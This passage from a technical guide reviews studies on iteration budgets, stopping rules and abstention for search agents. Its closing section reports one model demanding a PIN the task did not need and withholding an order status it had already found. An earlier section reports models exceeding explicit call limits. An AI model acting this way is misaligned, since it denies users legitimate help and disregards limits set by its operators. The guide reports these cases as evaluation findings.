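| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

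The whole gain came within the first three turns. Raising the limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the cost and lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Answer accuracy peaked at a limit of about seven turns, while abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% without search to 46.3% at a limit of 19. This loss was much smaller than in the model above, which lost 62% of its correct abstentions after 19 searches, probably partly because o4-mini did not have to use every search the limit allowed.

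Reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model reasons, had a similar effect. Moving o4-mini from low to high effort almost tripled the tokens used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. Answer accuracy rose by half a point and abstention accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The deep-research version of o4-mini, which runs long investigations, used about 38,900 tokens per correct response and abstained correctly less often than the ordinary version.

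Poor sources also led to more searching. When six of the models searched a web crawl with Wikipedia removed, each correct response cost 3.6 times as much as when they searched current Wikipedia. Answer accuracy was only 1.3 points lower, and abstention accuracy was almost the same. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the worst abstention accuracy, 46.5%.

Abstention varied with what the searches returned. The models abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when every relevant passage suggested that the question had no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every relevant passage seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer, because people mostly write down what they know. The comparison does not prove that the passages caused the abstentions, since a question that experts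 have publicly called unsolved may be easier to recognise as unanswerable even without those passages.

Earlier questions in a conversation also affected whether GPT-4o-mini abstained. In conversations of up to nine turns, it abstained less on the final question if the earlier ones had all been answerable or had been a mix of answerable and unanswerable. If they had all been unanswerable, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. In all three cases, the cost per correct response rose with the length of the conversation. A step limit that worked well in tests with single questions may therefore work less well in a long conversation.

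The researchers tried four remedies on six models. Three changed the instructions by adding a warning that the question may be unanswerable, the same warning with worked examples, or a separate step in which the model first judges whether the question can be answered. The fourth added ten invented documents per question to the corpus, each explaining why the information is unavailable.

| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Cost per correct response |
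|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate judgement first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Invented documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so the changes to the instructions would help less where users ask fewer such questions. The warning with examples gains 13.2 correct abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions and loses 1.8 right answers per 100 answerable ones. If both count equally, the warning is worth adding only when more than 12% of users' questions are unanswerable. The invented documents did little, perhaps because they ranked too low in the search results. They would also be hard to justify in a real corpus, because the researchers added them for answerable questions as well.

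### Where accuracy levels off

If the budget is too small, runs are cut off before the agent finishes. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, varied the budget of an agent that explores the data of a fictional bicycle factory. A language model first wrote a database query and then a question that the query's result answers, so every question is answerable. With DeepSeek V4-Flash and a budget of 10 tool calls, 118 of 258 runs ran out of calls, and accuracy was 63.6%. With 30 calls, only 11 runs did, and accuracy had stopped rising, with no measurable gain at 40 or 50. On a smaller version with 148 questions, the number of runs that ran out of calls fell from 62 to 3.

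Once truncation was rare, the agent used about 13 turns on average, so the limit had to be more than twice that. The average is a poor guide to setting the limit because only long runs reach it. A high limit also looks harmless in this study because there were no unanswerable questions, so extra calls could not lead the agent to answer one.

Gains from further searches usually shrink quickly. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested *Search-R1*, a model trained to use a search engine, on 200 questions with a fixed number of searches. The model answered 18.5% correctly with no search, 34% with one, 43% with two, 46% with three and 47% with four. When the model controlled when to stop, it answered 46.5% correctly, and 27% of its searches came when it could already have answered correctly.

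On 10 of the 200 questions, *Search-R1* found the right answer and then lost it by searching further. If it had stopped at the best moment on every question, it would have scored 51.5%, higher than with any of the fixed budgets. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes another trained agent that lost a right answer in this way. The agent was asked which word two authors had used to express distaste for the way dragons are portrayed. It had found the right answer, "fluffy", by the eighth step, but it continued for four more turns, met "soften" in some paraphrases and answered "softened".

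Harder questions need a much higher limit. Liu and Zhu estimate from recorded runs on BrowseComp-Plus that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, and a limit of 40 would keep 97% to 99.8%. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that an agent that had already retrieved the answer document would still answer correctly if the harness stopped it. When *K-BrowseComp* (2026) doubled the limit from 10 to 20 calls on questions about Korea, the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B-it fell by one point and that of K-EXAONE-236B-A23B rose by four.

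The step limit can also change which agent looks better. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compared an agent that only sends queries with one that can also process the list of candidate documents. With 10 decisions allowed, the first agent solved 50 of 128 tasks and the second solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. With 30 to 50 decisions, the second agent led by 12 to 13 percentage points. Builders should therefore compare agents at the step limit they intend to use.

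Poor evidence can lead an agent to abstain or to keep searching until its run is truncated at the step limit, and the two problems need different fixes. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with generated documents of controlled quality and allowed 100 calls. When the documents were irrelevant, GPT-5 models at low reasoning effort tended to abstain, while those at high effort kept searching until they ran out of calls. Even when every document was reliable, GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out in 32% of its runs, and it answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% at medium effort. A test that counted truncated runs as abstentions would wrongly make this agent look cautious.

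### Telling the agent its budget

An agent given a larger budget does not necessarily use it. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with different budgets on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching.

| Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches per question | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 14.0 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 0% |

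The agent searched about 14 times whether it had 30 calls or 100. It usually stopped because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck, and it had no information about how many calls were left. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about twice as often and reached the limit of 30 on 43% of the questions, so a limit that leaves one model with plenty of spare calls can constrain another. The accuracy figures are out of date, since GLM 5.1 reached 64% on a sample of BrowseComp when Liu and Zhu tested it in 2026.

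Liu and colleagues then added a budget tracker. At the start of the run, the agent gets brief advice on how to search when it has many or few calls left. After every tool result, the harness adds a line with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 10 calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as with 100 calls and no tracker, at two thirds of the cost. With a limit of 100, the tracker helped all three models tested on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, though some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

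The benefit was much larger in programming, where the limit was tight. On 500 software repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% with 50 calls and no tracker, and 55.4% with 50 calls and the tracker. With 60 calls and no tracker, it solved 53.2%. The agent used about 46 of its 50 calls on average, so finishing at the right time mattered a great deal.

These experiments did not measure abstention, so it is unknown whether a tracker helps or harms it. The line the harness adds also tells the agent to make the best use of its resources, which might encourage useless searches on an unanswerable question. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that a fixed budget can also act as a deadline. The harness can at least make abstention the default. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes a system whose instructions repeatedly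 state how many attempts remain. The agent returns "Not mentioned" if it still lacks the information after the last attempt.

The harness also has to enforce the limit. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with a budget that covered a whole batch of questions. The models often exceeded explicit limits and were poor at saving their calls for the questions where a search would help most. On one set of 500 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it searched every time. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only on the 39% of questions where this improved the reply. Nobody can know beforehand which questions those are, but the gap shows that even the first search is sometimes a mistake.

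### Picking a limit from one's own data

In published results, performance plateaus anywhere from about three searches to more than 30 calls, so builders have to measure the limit for their own system. The following procedure needs only labelled questions and a log of each run.

1. Collect answerable and unanswerable questions like those that users ask, and estimate how common each kind is in practice. With 200 answerable questions and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about six points either way, so a difference of one or two points between neighbouring budgets means little.
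2. Run the agent with a limit that it rarely reaches. Three times the length of an average run is a reasonable start, since accuracy levelled off at a little over twice the average for Dragic and colleagues' agent. Log every query, the cost, the call that first brought supporting evidence, and how the run ended.
3. Use the logs to estimate what smaller budgets would lose, by counting the successful runs that had their evidence in time. This estimate is optimistic, for the reason given above, but it rules out budgets that are clearly too small.
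4. Run the agent again at three or four of the remaining budgets, and show it the budget if the finished system will do so. Count right answers, wrong answers, false refusals, correct abstentions and truncated runs separately.
5. Score each budget with the chosen L and the price of a call, and weight the two kinds of question by how common they are. Take the smallest budget whose score is within the margin of error of the best.
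6. Read the truncated runs on answerable questions. If the last searches were still bringing in new evidence, raise the limit. If they repeated earlier ones, improve the queries instead.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the search index or the instructions.

In this invented example, 10% of users' questions are unanswerable and a call costs 0.005.

| | Budget of 15 | Budget of 40 |
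|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 70% | 74% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 12% | 14% |
| Unanswerable questions: wrong | 30% | 45% |
| Average number of calls | 9 | 14 |
| Score per question, L = 0 | 0.585 | **0.596** |
| Score per question, L = 3 | **0.171** | 0.083 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the larger budget scores slightly higher. With L = 3, the smaller budget scores twice as high as the larger one, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. Most of the difference comes from wrong answers, and the extra calls account for only 0.025 of it.

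## Stopping before the limit is reached

A good agent ends most runs before it uses up its iteration budget. A stopping rule is the condition on which the agent or its harness ends the search. A clock rule ends it after a fixed number of steps, a deadline rule at the last step the budget allows, and an evidence rule when the results so far justify stopping.

These rules can be hard to tell apart. Suppose three agents each have eight actions and must answer by the eighth. The first always answers at its sixth action, the second waits until its eighth, and the third answers after five useless results in a row. The table shows the action at which each agent answers.

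| Stopping rule | Source fails from the start | Source fails from the third result on | Source fails from the start, budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deadline | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Evidence | 6 | 8 | 6 |

In the first column, the clock and evidence agents behave identically and the deadline agent is only two steps behind, so their success rates would be similar. They differ more clearly when the failure starts later or the budget changes. With a budget of 16 actions, the deadline agent makes 15 useless searches before it answers.

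### Wald's sequential test

The standard model of an evidence rule comes from statistics. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes tests in which the number of observations is not fixed beforehand. After each observation, the tester accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or makes another observation. An inspector who checks items from a batch one at a time can stop early if the first few are clearly good or clearly bad.

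The decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other. For a search agent, the hypotheses could be that the source has failed and that it works. Suppose the agent judges 99% of results useless when the source has failed and 45% when it works, since many genuine results don't help either. Each result judged useless then multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.45, or 2.2, and each one judged useful multiplies it by 0.01/0.55, or about 0.018.

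To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the agent should conclude that the source has failed when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and that it works when the ratio falls to 1/19. Successive useless results raise the ratio to 2.2, 4.8, 10.6 and 23.4, so four in a row are enough to conclude that the source has failed. If the first result is useful, the ratio drops to 0.018, which is below 1/19, so the agent can trust the source at once. With an error rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 99 and the agent needs six useless results in a row.

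In a standard case with error rates of 3% or less, the sequential test needs on average about half as many observations as the best fixed-length test, according to *Sequential analysis* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The article also describes a version that assigns a penalty to each observation and each kind of error. That version continues as long as the probability of the hypothesis lies between two bounds, much as the search model above continued while the chance of success exceeded the penalty for a search.

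Wald's test assumes that the observations are independent and that the truth stays the same throughout. A search agent breaks the first assumption when it repeats queries, and a source that fails or recovers during the run breaks the second. A simple adjustment for changing sources is to count only consecutive useless results, resetting the count to zero after a useful one.

### Agents that judge well but search on

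*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, published in October 2026, examined whether agents stop based on the evidence in this way. The researchers took questions from HotpotQA and gave each one a small knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions per question, including answering. To make the source fail, they replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base.

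The source followed one of six schedules: it always worked, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. An agent that gave up at the first failure would do badly on sources that recover, and one that never gave up would use up its whole budget on a source that never recovered.

The researchers recorded the agent's judgments separately from its actions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result was useful or useless. The question and reply never appeared in the original conversation, so they could not affect what the agent did next.

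To find out what made an agent stop, the study compared runs at the same step. For example, suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. It judged all five useless in the first run, but in the second it judged the third useful and the last two useless. An agent that stops because failures have accumulated should answer more often in the first run. The difference, Δ, is the share of all-useless histories after which the agent answers, minus the share for histories with an earlier useful result. Δ is zero for an agent that stops based on how many steps it has taken or has left, because both runs are at the same step, and negative for an agent that answers more readily when it has found something useful.

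Comparing late steps with early ones would not have worked, because any agent that just waits would seem to respond to evidence. A simulated clock agent scored +0.5 on that measure and 0 on Δ.

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognised good results. In a further check, four of the five models called a supporting paragraph useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, while Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. *Search-R1* also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments mean little.

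After five useless judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them without being forced to. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Mistaken expectations about whether another search would help explain only part of the agents' behaviour. The researchers asked the agents, again on a copy of the conversation, to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued, but the other two models tested made different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

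### What telling the agent changed

The researchers then tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six schedules, and the second is Δ. In the last two rows, the harness ends the search.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2%, −0.11 | 26.3%, −0.02 | 44.8%, −0.06 | 50.9%, −0.07 |
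| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3%, −0.16 | 26.9%, −0.19 | 42.3%, −0.32 | 51.7%, +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8%, −0.18 | 31.2%, −0.10 | 46.4%, −0.20 | 58.1%, 0.00 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | 20.6%, −0.31 | 26.7%, +0.09 | 43.9%, −0.18 | 52.6%, +0.08 |
| Stated budget and a price per call | 32.6%, −0.18 | 31.7%, −0.17 | 45.8%, −0.19 | 57.5%, +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0%, −0.24 | 26.6%, −0.14 | 42.6%, −0.15 | not tested |
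| Rule enforced by the harness | 23.7%, +0.33 | 32.8%, +0.37 | 47.4%, +0.33 | 57.2%, +0.33 |
| Enforced rule and a stated budget | 37.5%, +0.21 | 33.7%, +0.27 | 47.8%, +0.20 | 57.8%, +0.19 |

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. Where the source recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

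Telling the models their budget and showing them a counter of remaining actions raised success for all four. But the three smaller models mostly waited until the limit, giving 51% to 79% of their answers at the last action when the source was dead. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. With a dead source, Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.0 to 14.4 tool calls per question, but its success rate stayed at about 5%.

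Under the written stopping rule, the agent was supposed to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule, and only partly. When the agent lost 0.05 points per call and earned 1 point for a correct answer, the smaller models still answered at the deadline. The running count appeared in the conversation after every result, and the agent had to weigh continuing against answering. This helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably, but only because that model stopped early regardless of the count.

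Claude Haiku 4.5 did not need an evidence rule to succeed. On 200 questions, it got 51.8% right unaided, 56.1% with the rule in words, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the stated price. With the price, it answered almost every question on a dead source, but a longer failure did not make it more likely to stop at a given step. Part of the price's lead over the enforced rule may come from a reminder about the answer format, which the runs with the price included and the enforced-rule runs did not. Even so, a builder who cares only about the success rate under a fixed budget should try stating a price first.

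Reasoning for longer did not solve the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a dead source, compared with 11% with it off. But where the source recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any genuine result on 47% of questions.

The researchers also offered a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search wasn't working, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%. Developers who add a second source therefore can't assume the agent will use it.

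### Letting the harness stop the search

In the enforced version, the harness removes the search tools for the next turn after five "useless" judgments in a row, so the agent can only answer. Average success rose for all four models in the table, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 50.1% to 59.8% on the full 300 questions. On a dead source, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38%. When the researchers doubled the budget, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models still typically answered at the sixth action.

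The positive Δ in these rows is expected, because the harness is designed to stop based on the evidence. The gain in success is more informative, but some of it comes from having to answer at some point. When the harness assigned "useless" verdicts at random, at each model's usual rate, success was only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than with real judgments. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random version achieved about three quarters of the gain.

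When failures are obvious, the harness can detect them without the model's judgment. A program that marked a result as useless if it contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words did about as well as the model. It did worse when the failed results were on topic. For the three smaller models, success was then 5 to 8 points lower with the word count than with the model's own judgment.

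Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. If an agent reasons in writing, the harness can instead search its next thought for phrases that dismiss the result. This method kept success within one point of the enforced rule for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models. It did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a judgment.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. It answered on 69 of 100 questions with a dead source, and at the same step it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had been failing for longer. But on the 65 of those questions where the enforced rule took effect, the unaided model had used up its budget 45% of the time. The rule raised its success on a dead source from 40% to 51%. Its average over all six schedules rose only from 63.2% to 65.3%,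 which could be chance with so few questions.

A threshold of five suits the experiment, in which sources recovered after at most three failures. When the source recovered only after five, the rule stopped the agent just before the good results arrived, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%. Most of the tested models are also small, and real tools fail in other ways besides returning unrelated paragraphs. When the useless results were on topic, the agents recognised 84% to 97% of them, and after five such judgments they still answered only 2% to 23% of questions.

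These results concern when to stop searching, but they do not show whether to abstain, because the enforced rule ends in an answer from memory, every question had a correct answer, and the scoring gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right 40% of the time. If an abstention earns nothing, abstaining every time would have scored better than those answers for any wrong-answer penalty L above 0.67. The three smaller models' forced answers were right 15% to 17% of the time, so their break-even penalty is about 0.2. A builder can keep the count and let the agent choose between answering and abstaining when the count reaches five, but the study did not test this.

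### Stopping when the evidence covers the question

Counting useless results detects a search that isn't making progress. A search can also go on too long because the agent doesn't notice that it already has what it needs. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks for this by comparing the evidence with a list of claims the answer depends on.

For the question about the Colorado orogeny, one claim would name the area that the eastern sector extends into, and another would give that area's elevation.

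1. Before the search, a model writes the expected claims from the question alone.
2. After each search, a small verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match.
3. The harness keeps the best label so far for each claim.
4. When every claim has a match, the search stops and the agent answers.

Roh and Han tested this on three sets of questions that need several facts each, with an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model and limited to eight rounds of search. On its own, the agent ran to its limit on 78% to 88% of questions. With claims written from the question, the check cut search rounds by 17%, 18% and 2% on the three sets, and any loss of accuracy stayed within the researchers' two-point margin. With claims taken from the test sets' own annotations, it cut them by 37%, 45% and 20%. A deployed system has no such annotations,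 so it would need better claims to achieve most of the possible saving.

The harness can also use the same check to make an agent continue. A larger agent (7 billion parameters) nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the evidence covered every claim. On the 511 such questions in HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 16% to 32% when the harness made the agent continue until every claim had a match or the budget ran out. Using the whole budget every time gave 31%, so the extra evidence mattered more than the extra steps. When the claims were written from the question, making the runs that stopped early continue raised accuracy over all questions by 3 to 7 points, depending on the question set.

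In these tests, the necessary paragraphs were always in the collection. Roh and Han also ran 1,000 HotpotQA questions against the whole of Wikipedia, using the annotated claims. The small agent's accuracy fell from 31% to 11%. The check found full coverage on only 6.4% of questions, and the agent answered 39% of those correctly. On the rest, the check let the search continue and the agent still answered at the end, although they describe this as abstaining.

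If the system had abstained whenever coverage was incomplete, it would have avoided about 850 wrong answers and lost about 84 right ones. That trade is worthwhile for any L above about 0.1. But even the answers with full coverage were wrong more often than right, so at L = 1 this agent should have answered none of them. Full coverage is useful evidence that an answer is right, but a builder still has to measure how often answers with full coverage are right.

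### Refusing to finish without traceable support

Some systems need a stricter check, because a single wrong figure in a report can cause trouble even if the surrounding text looks well supported. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes "evidence-carrying termination", in which an agent may declare a task complete only if a program can trace every part of the answer to a recorded tool result.

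Suppose the task is to find how much a shop's sales rose between March and April.

1. Before the run, the builder supplies a contract. It lists the values that the answer must contain, the shop and the dates they must refer to, and the calculations the agent may use.
2. During the run, the harness keeps a ledger with a receipt for every tool call, including whether the call succeeded and what its result covered.
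3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives the rise in sales, cites the receipts for the two months and names subtraction as the calculation.
4. A program checks that nothing is missing, that both receipts exist and cover the right shop and months, and that the subtraction gives the stated figure.
5. If any check fails, the program sends the agent back to work with the reason.

The final check involves no language model, so the same certificate always gets the same decision.

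Liu first created eight faulty completions for each of 36 synthetic tasks, with faults such as evidence about the wrong item, an altered figure or a citation of a receipt that didn't exist. The new check accepted none of the 288 faulty completions. An existing critic, which decides whether an agent may stop, accepted 252. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model that read the whole record accepted 56 and rejected 18 of the 36 sound completions, while the new check rejected none. The faults closely match the conditions that the new check tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch errors nobody anticipated.

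A second test let agents continue after a rejection. When the evidence was incomplete at the start, agents with the new check stopped too early in none of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 for agents with the existing critic and its usual controller. Each method had 132 runs in total, including those that began with enough evidence, and 97 ended in a supported answer with the new check, compared with 92 with the existing critic. The new check added 0.9 turns and about a quarter of a cent per run.

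A failed check does not prove that the task is impossible, so the design treats "stuck" as a separate decision with its own rule about whether any way forward remains. The contract can also let the agent complete the task with a calculation showing that all the relevant values are empty. This makes the abstention traceable and would suit the earlier question about a patient's allergies.

The program checks only that the answer follows from the record, so if a web page or database is wrong, a wrong answer based on it will pass. The builder must also know in advance what a complete answer contains, which is realistic for a monthly sales report but rarely for an open question from a user.

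### Abstaining at the last iteration

The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* has a separate ending for questions it cannot answer. A model labels each retrieved document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and adds a summary and a confidence score. The system keeps the irrelevant documents as a record of failed searches. In each round, the model reviews this pool of documents and answers if the evidence is sufficient. Otherwise, it lists the gaps and contradictions and writes a new query that avoids directions that have already failed.

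The second ending, called "informed abstention", is the final review at the limit described earlier. The system decides from the evidence whether to abstain, but only when it reaches the limit. It therefore uses the whole budget on a hopeless question, even if the model could have recognised the question as hopeless after two rounds.

The researchers never tested this ending on unanswerable questions. They used 2,000 questions from each of five ordinary test sets, with GPT-4.1-mini and up to five or six rounds, and reported only measures of correct answers. On HotpotQA, the system matched the expected answer exactly on 51.1% of questions, compared with 47.0% for the best competing method. Discarding the irrelevant documents lowered the exact-match score on another set from 50.8% to 47.1%, which suggests that a record of failed searches is worth keeping. But the paper gives no abstention rate,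 so it doesn't show how often the system abstains correctly or how many false refusals it produces. Builders who use the idea would have to measure both themselves.

### Giving up in the middle of reasoning

An agent also spends money on long chains of reasoning, many of which go wrong early. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model abstain at any point while it is writing. They use the earlier scoring rule with no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0) and a fixed reward r for an abstention. At each token, the system estimates the expected reward from continuing, which under this rule is the chance that the final answer will be right. If this estimate falls below r, the model stops and abstains.

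The estimate comes from a probe, a very small neural network that takes the model's internal activations as input. To train it, the researchers had the model attempt many problems, marked each final answer right or wrong, and gave every position in the solution the same mark. The probe thus learns to estimate how often similar partial solutions lead to a right answer.

The tests covered two models and two sets of mathematics problems, one at school level and one at competition level. On the competition problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative that made the decision before the solution began or at one fixed point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% right when it answered everything and 91% when it abstained on 90%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

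However, abstaining on 90% of questions would also cut Phi-3-mini's right answers by 60%. Out of 100 problems, it would give about 6 right answers instead of 16, and about 4 wrong ones instead of 84. This makes sense only if errors do serious harm or if something better, such as a stronger model, handles the skipped questions.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, their rule does at least as well as never abstaining. It can do worse than deciding at a fixed later point if a solution looks bad for a while and then recovers. This matters more for search agents, because a single result can greatly change the chance of success. Suppose r is 0.3 and the agent has a 25% chance of success. One more search will either raise this to 50% or lower it to zero, with equal probability. An agent following the rule abstains and earns 0.3. An agent that searched once more, and abstained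 only if the result was bad, would earn 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The extra search is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.1.

The experiments covered mathematics and avoiding toxic text, without search tools. The method needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models through an API usually don't provide. Builders who run an open-weight model themselves can use the method, but they should retrain the probe on complete agent runs, including the tool results.

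### Matching the rule to the system

The right design depends mainly on what the builder can specify in advance and what the harness can see.

| System | Suitable rule | What the builder has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool that may fail or drift off topic | Harness stops the search after a run of useless results | A judgment of each result and a limit that allows for recovery |
| Questions that need several separate facts | Stop when the evidence covers every claim | A model that writes the claims and a verifier |
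| Reports from databases with known fields | No completion without a valid certificate | A contract for each type of task and a reliable record of tool calls |
| Long reasoning on a self-hosted model | Abstain when the expected reward falls below r | A probe trained on complete, marked runs |

Builders should use their own logs to set the limit on consecutive useless results. To test a limit of five, for example, a builder can count the runs that ended in a supported right answer but found the decisive evidence only after five useless results in a row. A limit of five would have stopped these runs before they found it. If there are many such runs, the limit should be higher, or the harness should require a different kind of query or a second source before it ends the search.

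One harness can combine several of these rules. In the High Plains run, the agent could answer as soon as its evidence covered both the area and the elevation. If the article were missing, the search would end after several useless results in a row, and the agent would then answer from memory only if its confidence exceeded the threshold for the chosen L. Otherwise it would abstain. The iteration budget would end the run if the other rules failed to. None of the studies tested this combination, and they offer the least evidence on the final choice between answering and abstaining.

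## Finding and reducing false refusals

An abstention alone doesn't show whether the question was unanswerable. Its reliability as evidence depends on both the agent and how common unanswerable questions are.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and the agent abstains on 80 of these and on 5% of the other 900, which is 45. Of its 125 abstentions, 80 are warranted, or 64%. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the agent abstains at the same rates, it abstains on 16 of these and on 49 of the other 980, so 16 of its 65 abstentions are warranted, or 25%.

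If u is the share of unanswerable questions, a the abstention accuracy and f the share of answerable questions on which the agent abstains, then

share of abstentions that are warranted = au / (au + f(1 − u))

On a test set in which half the questions are unanswerable, 94% of the same agent's abstentions would be warranted, so false refusals would look rare. With 20 unanswerable questions in 1,000, the agent would have to cut f, the share of answerable questions it refuses, from 5% to about 0.4% for 80% of its abstentions to be warranted. Builders should therefore read a random sample of abstentions from real use. In a sample of 40, about 14 would be false refusals in the first case above and 30 in the second.

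### Tracing a false refusal to its cause

Some apparent false refusals are errors in the test. Xie and colleagues told their grading model to count expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions, so it could mark a correct answer with heavy caveats as a false refusal. The source text can also be damaged. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) describes a financial report in which an interest rate of 11.00 became 1100 when the PDF was converted to text. An agent working from that text is right to decline to give the rate.

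For the rest, the run's log usually points to one of five causes.

| Cause | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never retrieved the evidence | No search result contains a supporting passage | Different queries, another search method or a second source |
| It retrieved the evidence but did not recognise it | A supporting passage is in the results, but the agent never opened it, dismissed it or forgot it | A list of findings to review before abstaining, or a separate verifier |
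| The budget cut the run short | The count of steps, seconds or tokens is at its limit, often with no final message | A higher limit if new evidence was still arriving, or a step reserved for the answer |
| The agent took a passing tool error as final | An error message, then an abstention without a second attempt | Automatic retries and a list of alternative tools |
| The instructions made it too cautious | The agent has a supporting passage but cites a rule or calls the evidence insufficient | New wording, tested on answerable questions too |

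Checking for the first two signs requires knowing which passages support the answer. A test set can include those passages, but for a question from real use, someone has to find the answer first.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) checks, in order, whether the right page appeared in any search result, whether the agent opened it, and whether the agent then drew the right answer from it. In one run the paper describes, the search results included three of the four pages that held the evidence for a question about a mosque. The agent instead opened a list of the largest mosques twice and named the wrong mosque. More searching would not have helped, because the right pages were already in the search results.

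Most studies that trace failures in this way look at wrong answers rather than abstentions, and they disagree about the usual cause. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp to the exploration stage, before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models. The agent's main error was never looking for the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of these runs. The retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word in 25%.

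Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues also kept only runs in which annotators could identify the error from the log, which may have excluded some where the evidence never appeared. Missing evidence accounted for a larger share of failures among the agents that made the fewest tool calls (29% to 33%) than among those that made the most (16% to 19%), so builders need to count the causes in their own logs.

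An agent can find the answer and still fail to report it. In a run described in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.6 had to report the status of an order. It asked the customer for a PIN that the task didn't require, then tried and failed to log in with it 18 times. It also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN until the run timed out after ten minutes. A builder can look for the cause of such a failure by giving the model only the question and the relevant tool result. If the model answers correctly, it probably overlooked the result among everything else in the run, and a short list of findings may help. If it still fails, it needs help interpreting the evidence.

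Developers also need to check why runs were cut off before raising the limit. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tested agents on tasks that span several devices, classified the runs that had reached their limit. In 44.6% the agent still lacked information from the source device, in 34.9% it had reached the final operation but could not complete it, and in 20.5% it had failed to recover from an error. A higher limit is most likely to help the first group.

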